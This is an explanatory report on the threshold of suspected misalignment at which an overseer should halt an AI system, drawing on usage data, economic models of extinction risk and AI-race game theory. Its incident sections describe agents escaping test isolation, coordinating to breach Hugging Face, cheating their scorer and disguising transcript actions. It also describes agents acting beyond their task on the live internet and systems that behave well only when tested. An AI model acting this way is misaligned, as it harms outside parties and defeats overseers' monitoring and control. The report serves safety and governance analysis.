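Revenue understates what customers would lose, because they generally buy a service only if they expect it to be worth more than its price. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The other 91.5% bring in only a small amount of advertising revenue, and none of these figures measures how much they benefit.

Business use is growing quickly. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express. A group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier.

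But there is less evidence of results than of spending. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

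If AI has raised a team's coding activity from 100 to 280 but its releases only from 100 to 130, taking the AI away would cut coding activity by 64% and releases by 23%. An overseer who estimated $B$ from the lost coding activity would therefore greatly overestimate it. Even the 23% drop would occur only if the team had no other AI to use.

Neither finding shows that the benefits are small. The McKinsey figure counts companies that report any effect, so it could stay flat even if those effects doubled in size. A count of software releases also leaves out improvements in quality. Customers would probably lose more from a halt now than a year ago, since they use AI much more, but their loss has almost certainly grown more slowly than their spending.

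### Slower research inside the developer

Developers also use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outside group appears to have checked them. Anthropic reported earlier that its model writes more than 80% of the code it ships, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). This share is probably a poor guide to research speed, for the same reason that coding activity is a poor guide to software releases.

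If the 26% of work that Claude leads stopped for 90 days while everything else carried on, Anthropic would lose roughly 23 days of research, assuming each part of the work contributes equally to progress. The loss could be smaller, since staff could lead the work themselves or go back to an older model. It could be larger if the remaining 74% depends on code that Claude writes.

Anthropic seems to expect this part of the cost to keep growing. In Zvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer could avoid the cost by withdrawing a suspect model from customers while still using it internally, but the model could then influence the research behind its successors.

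### The next-best model

So far these figures mostly compare having a developer's AI with having none, whereas $B$ measures only the gain over the next-best system.

Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. But many customers think Anthropic's models are worth paying extra for, since the company took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel.

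Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Halting those models could still cost customers little, because customers will switch to a new model even if it's only slightly better. If a new model is worth $100 a day to a customer and the old one is worth $95 at the same price, the customer will move all their spending to the new model, but halting it would cost them only $5 a day.

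A halt could cost the developer much more than it costs everyone else. If the customer moved to a rival, the developer would lose the whole sale, while the customer would lose only the small difference in quality.

OpenAI's recent releases show how much $B$ can vary from one model to the next. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, according to the Wall Street Journal report. GPT-6.2 then had a weak debut, and revenue was flat for the next two months, which the Journal's sources largely blame on that debut. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the two. If OpenAI had halted GPT-6.2 and kept selling GPT-6, it might have lost little revenue, although the newer model may have stopped some customers from leaving.

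### How much of the benefit does a pause destroy?

A pause delays the benefit of an aligned system, and how much of that benefit is lost depends on whether the pause also delays the end of the system's advantage over its rivals. Suppose a new model would be ahead of the next-best one for 180 days. If a rival will catch up on a fixed date, a 90-day pause eliminates half of the benefit. If the pause delays the rival by 90 days too, the full benefit still arrives, 90 days late. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that delay reduces its value by about 1.2%.

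How much suspicion should justify a pause depends heavily on whether the pause would lose some of the benefit or only delay it. In the earlier example of a pause that settles whether the system is misaligned, with $B$ at 10 and $L$ at 100, the overseer should pause once the probability of misalignment reaches 4.8% if half of the benefit would be lost, but only 0.12% if all of it would arrive late.

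Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Falling behind may be permanent, even if the delayed revenue arrives later.

A pause only delays much of the benefit to customers. A company that automates its accounts three months late loses three months of savings and keeps the rest. But some benefits are lost if they are delayed, such as a treatment for someone who is dying.

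### Which costs are rising?

The cost of switching off everything a developer sells has clearly risen. Anthropic's revenue per day grew almost thirtyfold between the first half of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's also grew quickly until September, then levelled off. Developers also seem to have more and more to lose from stopping their own internal use of AI, but the main evidence is Anthropic's assessment of itself.

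The cost of halting a single model isn't clearly rising. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026. Some of that fall must reflect cheaper computing, but it also suggests buyers have good alternatives. AI as a whole can become far more valuable while each new model adds less to what's already available.

Gans's premise is therefore most plausible when a halt would leave customers with no good substitute, such as a shutdown of every leading model at once. It supports a laxer threshold for a single model much less when an older or cheaper one could do most of the same work.

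## Does the harm from missing a misaligned system rise faster?

Most of the abilities that make an AI system more useful also let it do more damage. A system that can find security flaws to fix them can also use them to break in. If it has access to a company's servers, it can repair or wreck them. If it can work for days without supervision, it saves its users a lot of time, but a misaligned system would also have days to act before anyone looked. $B$ and $L$ therefore tend to rise together, and greater capability justifies a laxer threshold only if $B$ rises by a larger percentage than $L$.

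$L$ could rise faster because a system's benefit depends on the work people give it, while the damage depends on everything it can reach. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage 100 servers, of which 10 need updating. An aligned agent updates 10 servers, but a misaligned one could damage all 100. If the company then extends the agent's access to 1,000 servers, of which 20 need updating, the benefit doubles and the potential damage rises tenfold. But companies limit the damage by keeping backups and separating their networks, and they can also use AI to defend them.

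### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests but meant to keep the AI agents isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these restrictions, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

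OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

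The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the breach. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had found them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

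Customers want AI agents to be persistent and work together, but here those traits made the damage worse. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Aligned agents could cooperate just as well, which would raise $B$ too. But OpenAI hadn't expected these agents to cooperate, and an overseer who judged each one as if it worked alone would have underestimated $L$.

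The breach was also a miss, though an unusual one, because an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. They closed one known security hole, rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag the activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

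In OpenAI's account, the people who could have stopped the tests didn't have this evidence, so nobody weighed it and decided that the tests were too valuable to stop. The threshold formula assumes that the overseer uses everything her organisation knows. That assumption didn't hold here, so even a very strict threshold wouldn't have helped.

### Unsanctioned actions in UK tests

AISI had a similar problem later that month. In 10 of its 122 tests of seven models on two cybersecurity challenges, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that they included sending malicious files to real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so these agents didn't have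 to break out of anything. Their attempts failed, and AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison, reports no known harm outside the tests.

Both incidents happened with weakened safeguards, so they probably overstate how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But developers can't test a model's full abilities without removing some safeguards, so some of this risk arises before a model reaches customers.

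The harm in both cases was small, but it doesn't show how bad a catastrophe could be. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and used it mainly to look for clues about a test. An agent with the same access that wanted to cause damage could have done far more. $L$ depends on both what misaligned systems can do and how many of them want to cause damage. The incidents are good evidence that ability is growing, but they provide little evidence about how common the worst aims are.

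### Tests may become less informative

Capability can also make misses more likely, because a misaligned system that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Suppose that, in the earlier example, this shrinks the gap between the average scores of misaligned and aligned systems from 2 points to 1. For the more useful system, with $B$ at 10, $L$ at 100 and a prior of 2%, the best cut-off rises from 1.79 to 2.09. The overseer then misses 86% of misaligned systems instead of 42%, although her halting threshold is still 9.1%.

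The misses increase because she would run the system without a test, and the weaker test rarely provides enough evidence to change her mind. For the more dangerous system, with $L$ at 10,000, she would halt without a test, so the weaker test leads to more false alarms instead, and she halts over 99% of aligned systems, up from 69%. As tests become less informative, the decision depends more on the prior and on $B/L$, the inputs a developer can most easily get wrong.

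The July breach gives some idea of how much agents already think about tests. OpenAI calls the agents' reasoning about the scorer "metagaming", which means thinking about how training or evaluation works in order to get a higher reward. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but an overseer who relied on those transcripts could still have been misled.

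The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct what happened. More capable systems might not leave such a clear record.

None of these figures measures how often a model knows it is being tested. That can be hard to establish even afterwards. AISI, for example, couldn't tell how far its agents had recognised that they were acting against real people. An agent that wrongly thought it was in a simulation could still have hurt someone.

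### How much risk would faster growth justify?

So far $L$ has been whatever damage a misaligned system might do. Economists have also studied the extreme case, in which it kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Chad Jones (2023) asks how much of that risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Jones also made the spending proposal that Gans was responding to.

In Jones's simplest model, a planner decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year, the AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for a year therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption, against an expected loss of 6% (a 1% chance of losing six times a year's consumption), so the planner should start. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and the planner should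 stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, which economists call log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about 33%.
- If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make life, the planner stops much sooner. In Jones's middle case, the AI runs for 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

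If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and only a 10% gain, so the planner never starts running the AI, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody can currently distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, so we can't use the model to decide whether to run any real AI.

Jones's second model is closer to the halting decision. The planner either adopts AI permanently, with a single chance of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. The highest acceptable risk is again $B/(B+L)$, where $L$ is the value of the whole future without AI and $B$ is what aligned AI would add to it. The table applies his formula to his middle case, in units worth about one year of today's average consumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

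| What aligned AI delivers | $B$ | $L$ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 17 | 325 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited wealth immediately | 25 | 325 | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 133 | 325 | 29% |

If there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, even unlimited wealth improves on today's living standards by at most a sixth, and ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway. Longer lives are worth much more because their value doesn't diminish in the same way. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how long people live.

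Caring more about future generations doesn't necessarily make the planner more cautious. If she discounts the future much less, the highest risk she would accept for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation benefits from the longer lives. Many people would find 91% hard to accept, and it depends on comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. A planner who could wait for a safer system wouldn't have to give up those longer lives for good.

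Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work is still reducing the risk. He also points out that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a pause to Jones's simpler model. A six-month pause reduces the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, but AI would otherwise have provided growth of 30% a year during that time. The pause is worthwhile only when extra consumption keeps its value fairly well and either the risk falls to 0.9% or the planner discounts the future lightly. In those cases the planner runs the AI for many years, so a small reduction in annual risk adds up. These safety gains are small, though, and a pause that halved the risk would look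 much better. Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause, and with the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some further cases.

Jones's more recent work emphasises spending on safety. He estimates that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk from AI, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). The best amount averaged just over 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations. In about a third of them, it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending wouldn't reduce it.

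The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $86,000. By the same arithmetic, a system that provided a one-off benefit of 1% of GDP, or $860 per person, would justify only about a 1 in 12,000 risk of killing everyone.

### The case for moving fast, then pausing

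In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that this kind of reasoning leaves out people who will die without advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them immediately, but for whom refusing it is also dangerous.

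In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. With aligned superintelligence, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. $L$ is therefore 40 years per person and $B$ is 1,360, so the highest acceptable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

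Like Jones's second model, this compares launching AI immediately with never launching it. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, which saves 2 people in every 100 on average. But about 2.5 in every 100 die of ordinary causes in that year, and 2 of them would have survived if AI had been launched immediately. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. If safety work instead halves the risk every year, the best delay is 2.6 years.

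Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest when researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and pausing before releasing it widely. In his main scenarios with a 20% initial risk, the best pause is between 3.6 months and 1.3 years in seven of eight cases.

The pause comes when the system is extremely valuable and developers might be most reluctant to halt. In those scenarios, the first 3.6 months of safety work reduce the risk by about 30%, for instance from 20% to 14%, which saves 6 people in every 100. Fewer than 1 in 100 would die of other causes during the wait, so the pause saves roughly ten times as many lives as are lost during it.

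Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may achieve little and make people less willing to pause again. During a long pause, computing hardware could keep improving, so that progress is suddenly much faster when the pause ends. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decisions.

### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics think the risk is too high for any such trade. Bostrom says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain and call for a global ban. They seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

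This is mostly a disagreement about facts. A 99% risk would be above Bostrom's own limit of 97%. Under his timing model, the best choice would then be to wait about 36 years if safety work reduced the risk by 1% a year, to wait only about five years if it reduced the risk by 50% a year, and never to launch if it made no progress. Someone who shares all of Bostrom's values could therefore support a very long ban if they thought disaster was nearly certain and safety work was slow.

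Others object to Bostrom considering only the interests of people alive today, measured mainly by the length and quality of their lives. In an online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit argued that this leaves out much of what people care about, such as whether their children have happy lives and whether the world ends. Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality.

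Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view of ethics all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments do far more for current citizens than for people who might live in the distant future, and that people who want more time for their children may also want less delay for their parents.

Counting future people can change the answer. Suppose waiting would produce a safe AI, but only after everyone alive today has died. Future people would then benefit from AI whether we launch now or wait, but they would never exist if launching now caused extinction. If their lives together count for 100 times as much as the remaining lives of people alive today, $L$ rises from 40 to 4,040 and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 25%. If they count for 1,000 times as much, it falls to about 3%.

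Extinction is also irreversible. A society that waits can still launch a superintelligence later, but if it launches a misaligned one, it may never get another chance. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits if some of its harms are hard to undo. Bostrom answers that delay is also irreversible for everyone who dies during it. Both points are correct, and the disagreement is largely over whether losing humanity's future is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

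### When does $L$ outgrow $B$?

$L$ probably outgrows $B$ when systems first become able to cause a catastrophe. The worst a misaligned system could do might then go from an expensive security breach to millions of deaths, while few systems will be thousands of times more useful than their predecessors. $L$ also grows faster if developers give systems far more access than their work requires, or if misaligned agents cooperate in ways nobody planned for.

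$B$ can catch up with $L$ if defences improve quickly enough to contain the damage, or if misaligned systems rarely have goals more harmful than getting a higher test score. It can also catch up once the worst systems could already kill everyone. After that, how much $B$ grows depends on the kind of benefit. If AI mainly makes people richer, and wealth soon stops improving their lives, $B$ levels off as well. If AI greatly extends people's lives, and only those now alive count, $B$ can become much larger than $L$.

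But the largest values of $B$ in these models represent the benefits of having advanced AI at all. Halting one suspect system usually only delays those benefits, while a single misaligned system might cause the whole loss. Even if an aligned system would prevent every death in the world, halting it for 30 days would lead to about 5 million deaths, or roughly 0.06% of the population. Counting only people alive today, as Bostrom does, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

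## Why might competing developers accept more risk than society would?

So far, this report has assumed that the overseer who sets the halting threshold counts every gain and loss, whoever it falls on. A company deciding whether to halt its own system would weigh them differently. Halting may lose it customers or a technical lead to its rivals, while much of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on other people. If a rival is about to release something similar, halting may not prevent the harm at all.

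Let $b$ be the developer's own forgone benefit and $r$ its competitive cost, which is what it loses to rivals by halting, whether or not its system was aligned. Let $s$ be the share of the harm that it bears and $q$ the chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway. Running the system is then worth $(1-p)b - p\,s(1-q)L$ to the developer on average, and halting is worth $-r$. Halting is better for the developer when

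$$p > \frac{b+r}{b+s(1-q)L}$$

A developer that has no rivals and bears all of the harm itself has the same threshold as before. The table starts with this case, where $b$ is 1 and $L$ is 99, and makes one change in each row.

| Situation | $r$ | $s$ | $q$ | Halting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, and the developer bears all the harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Halting also loses ground to rivals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
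| The developer also bears only a quarter of the harm | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 8% |
| A rival would also cause the same harm half the time | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 15% |

The developer in the last row has the facts right, but it accepts a probability of misalignment fifteen times as high as the first developer does. If $r$ rises to $s(1-q)L$, which is about 12 in the last row, the threshold reaches 100% and the developer never halts. It would keep running a system it knew to be misaligned, because it would lose more by halting than from its share of the harm.

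Society has less reason than a developer to count $r$ and $q$. Rivals gain most of what a developer loses to them, so $r$ is largely a transfer, although it becomes a real loss if the rivals are less careful. A regulator who could halt every developer should ignore $q$, but one who could halt only one company should allow for it, because she needs to know that company's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other developers' systems would pose anyway. Some developers' written safety rules also make allowances for rivals.

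Customers usually get more from a system than they pay for it, so $b$ may be smaller than the benefit to society, which would make developers stricter than society. If the developer in the first row captured only half of the benefit, its threshold would be 0.5%, and it would halt some systems that society would want to run. Developers are too lax only if the other effects outweigh this one.

Greater usefulness can widen the gap between the two thresholds. Suppose the system becomes ten times as useful, so that $b$ and $r$ both rise to 10, while $L$ stays at 99. Society's threshold rises from 1% to 9%, but the threshold in the last row rises from 15% to 89%. If $L$ also rises tenfold, neither threshold changes.

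### When each developer waits for the other

The value of $q$ depends on what the rival does. Suppose both developers are in the position described in the last two rows, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is misaligned. Each will keep running its system if the other does, because $q$ is then 0.5 and the threshold is 15%, but will halt if the other has halted, because $q$ is then 0 and the threshold is 8%. So they could both carry on or both halt, and neither would gain by changing course alone.

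*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern between countries. In its model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, two countries each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be only moderately worse than coming second, both race. If it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too.

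They also find cases in which the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. A halt by the leading developer could therefore fail to stop the race, even if the leader has the most to lose from a catastrophe.

### Cutting safety to win

Competition can also lead developers to do less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

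A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and $1-e$ to each of the others, where $e$ is the teams' "enmity". Teams don't mind who wins if $e$ is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If enmity is 1, the second team gets nothing if it loses, so it will cut its safety level almost to 0 for a chance of winning. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could match the leader's score by dropping to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. Letting the leader win is just as good, because it gives the second team a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

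The table uses their formulas to give the average risk of disaster for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
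| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does giving teams information about their positions in the race. A team that knows nothing about its position chooses a moderate level of safety, but it has a reason to choose less if it knows a rival is close behind.

### Does a bigger prize make the race more dangerous?

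The prize in this model is always worth 1, so the model can't directly show what happens when AI becomes more valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) fills part of this gap by showing that multiplying the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same factor leaves every team's choice of safety unchanged. If winning and losing both became ten times as valuable, the race would be no more dangerous. The teams' choices depend on the gap between the winner's and the losers' payoffs, as a share of the winner's payoff.

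But this result assumes that a disaster destroys only what the teams hope to gain from AI. Suppose each team also has something worth 1, such as its existing business or its members' lives, that it would keep if a rival won but lose in a disaster. If winning adds 1 and a rival's success adds nothing, the winner has 2 and the loser has 1, which is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. If winning adds 9, the winner has 10 and the loser still has 1, so the enmity is 0.9. With two fully informed teams, this increase in enmity raises the risk of disaster from 23% to 38%. So a bigger prize makes the race more dangerous when the teams have other things to lose, because those things matter less relative to the prize.

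Bova and colleagues study one way to narrow the gap, a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives away half, and the teams value the donations as highly as winning the money themselves, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5. Bova and colleagues find that such a promise can in theory make full safety the best choice and leave every developer better off on average. The promise only works if rivals believe it, though, and a company powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

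### Racing or pacing

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react to one another, but real developers can speed up or slow down when their rivals do, which makes it possible to reward restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, $g$, between 0 and 1.

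There is no risk of disaster while neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once either firm's capability moves ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time, and widening the gap never makes one less likely. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of its own progress and falls by a smaller amount, $\beta$, for each unit of its rival's progress.

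Suppose both firms start level with safety. If they pace, they advance together at speed $g$, and their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ a year with no risk. If they race, their profits grow faster, at $\alpha-\beta$, but a disaster may end them. Let $\rho$ be the rate at which the firms discount future profits and $\lambda$ the hazard, the yearly rate at which disasters occur, which is constant in the simplest case. As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two options are worth

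$$\text{pacing} = \frac{1}{\rho - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad \text{racing} = \frac{1}{\rho + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right side is the extra growth that the firms get from racing, so they do better by pacing when the hazard is at least that large. If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value from the same starting point.

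For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 6%, $\beta$ is 2%, $g$ is 0.5, the hazard is 3.5% and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Pacing is then worth 12.5 years of current profit and racing about 10.5. If both firms were ten times as profitable, each option would be worth ten times as much, and pacing would still be worth more by the same proportion. The level of profit doesn't affect the choice because a more profitable firm also has more profit to lose in a disaster.

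A larger gain from further progress can make the firms prefer racing to pacing. If $\alpha$ rises to 10%, racing is worth 18.2 years of profit and pacing 16.7. In this model, a system that is already very useful gives them no extra reason to race unless the next system would be even more useful. As in Armstrong's model, this result depends on the firms having only their profits at stake. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about losses to society, but larger profits would make that concern count for less.

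Both firms may race even when both would be better off pacing. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth at the rate $\alpha$ without getting the benefits of joint pacing, and its rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing therefore remains a stable outcome until the effective hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. With the original numbers, stable pacing from a level start is impossible below a hazard of 2%, and racing stops being stable above 3%. Between 2% and 3%, either can happen. The firms can sustain pacing in that range if each paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other stops.

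Fiercer competition widens the range of risk in which both racing and pacing are stable. If $\beta$ rises from 2% to 5%, the lower limit of that range falls from 2% to 0.5%, while the upper limit stays at 3%. Pacing becomes stable at much lower levels of risk because the firms gain little growth when they both race, but racing also remains stable because neither firm can safely slow down alone.

A risk high enough to sustain pacing when firms start out safe may not be enough to stop firms that are already ahead of safety. Those firms would have to pause until safety caught up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. With the original numbers and a hazard of 3.5%, two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about 3.6 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would race instead.

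### What rivals can see

Developers often have unreleased models that are more capable than the ones they sell. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm can see its rival's progress, pacing becomes harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead before its rival notices and keep that lead even if the rival then races too.

The effect of a delay in disclosure depends on how close the firms already are to preferring a race. In the example, a hazard of 2.5% would sustain pacing with any delay up to about eight years. At 2.1%, just above the limit below which even immediate disclosure wouldn't sustain pacing, a delay of more than 16 months would be too long. If the hazard is high enough, the firms would keep pacing however long the delay. Outside evaluators who work inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on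 its unreleased systems.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information from Fudenberg and Koh because the teams in their model can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a rival that breaks an informal agreement. Transparency therefore looks more helpful when developers can respond to what they learn, and more dangerous at the end of a race, when they have no time to respond.

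### How much would a common rule slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the difference between racing and following a common rule. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

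When the labs race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the probability to 6%.

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. Gan then set the market's reward for a head start at whatever level would make labs in the model choose that share. The model estimates how much a common rule would change if real labs raced this fast and faced this much risk, but it can't show that they do. The estimate also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If extra time brought no new safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so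 labs wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it.

The model helps separate the reasons for racing. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle. The hurdle is 0.25% under a common rule, which compensates the labs for getting their profits a month later, and 8.3% for a racing lab. Sharing the hazard adds 0.5 percentage points, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5. These two effects correspond roughly to a low $s$ and a high $r$ in the private threshold formula.

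The two reasons reinforce each other. If finishing early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest continued but each lab counted all the hazard it created, the probability would fall to 33%. Either change has a large effect on its own because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard in effect gives triple weight to everything it gains from speed. Gan attributes 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule to the contest, averaging over the two orders in which the contest and the uncounted hazard could be removed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%, so the claim that the contest matters most depends on a high estimate of the risk.

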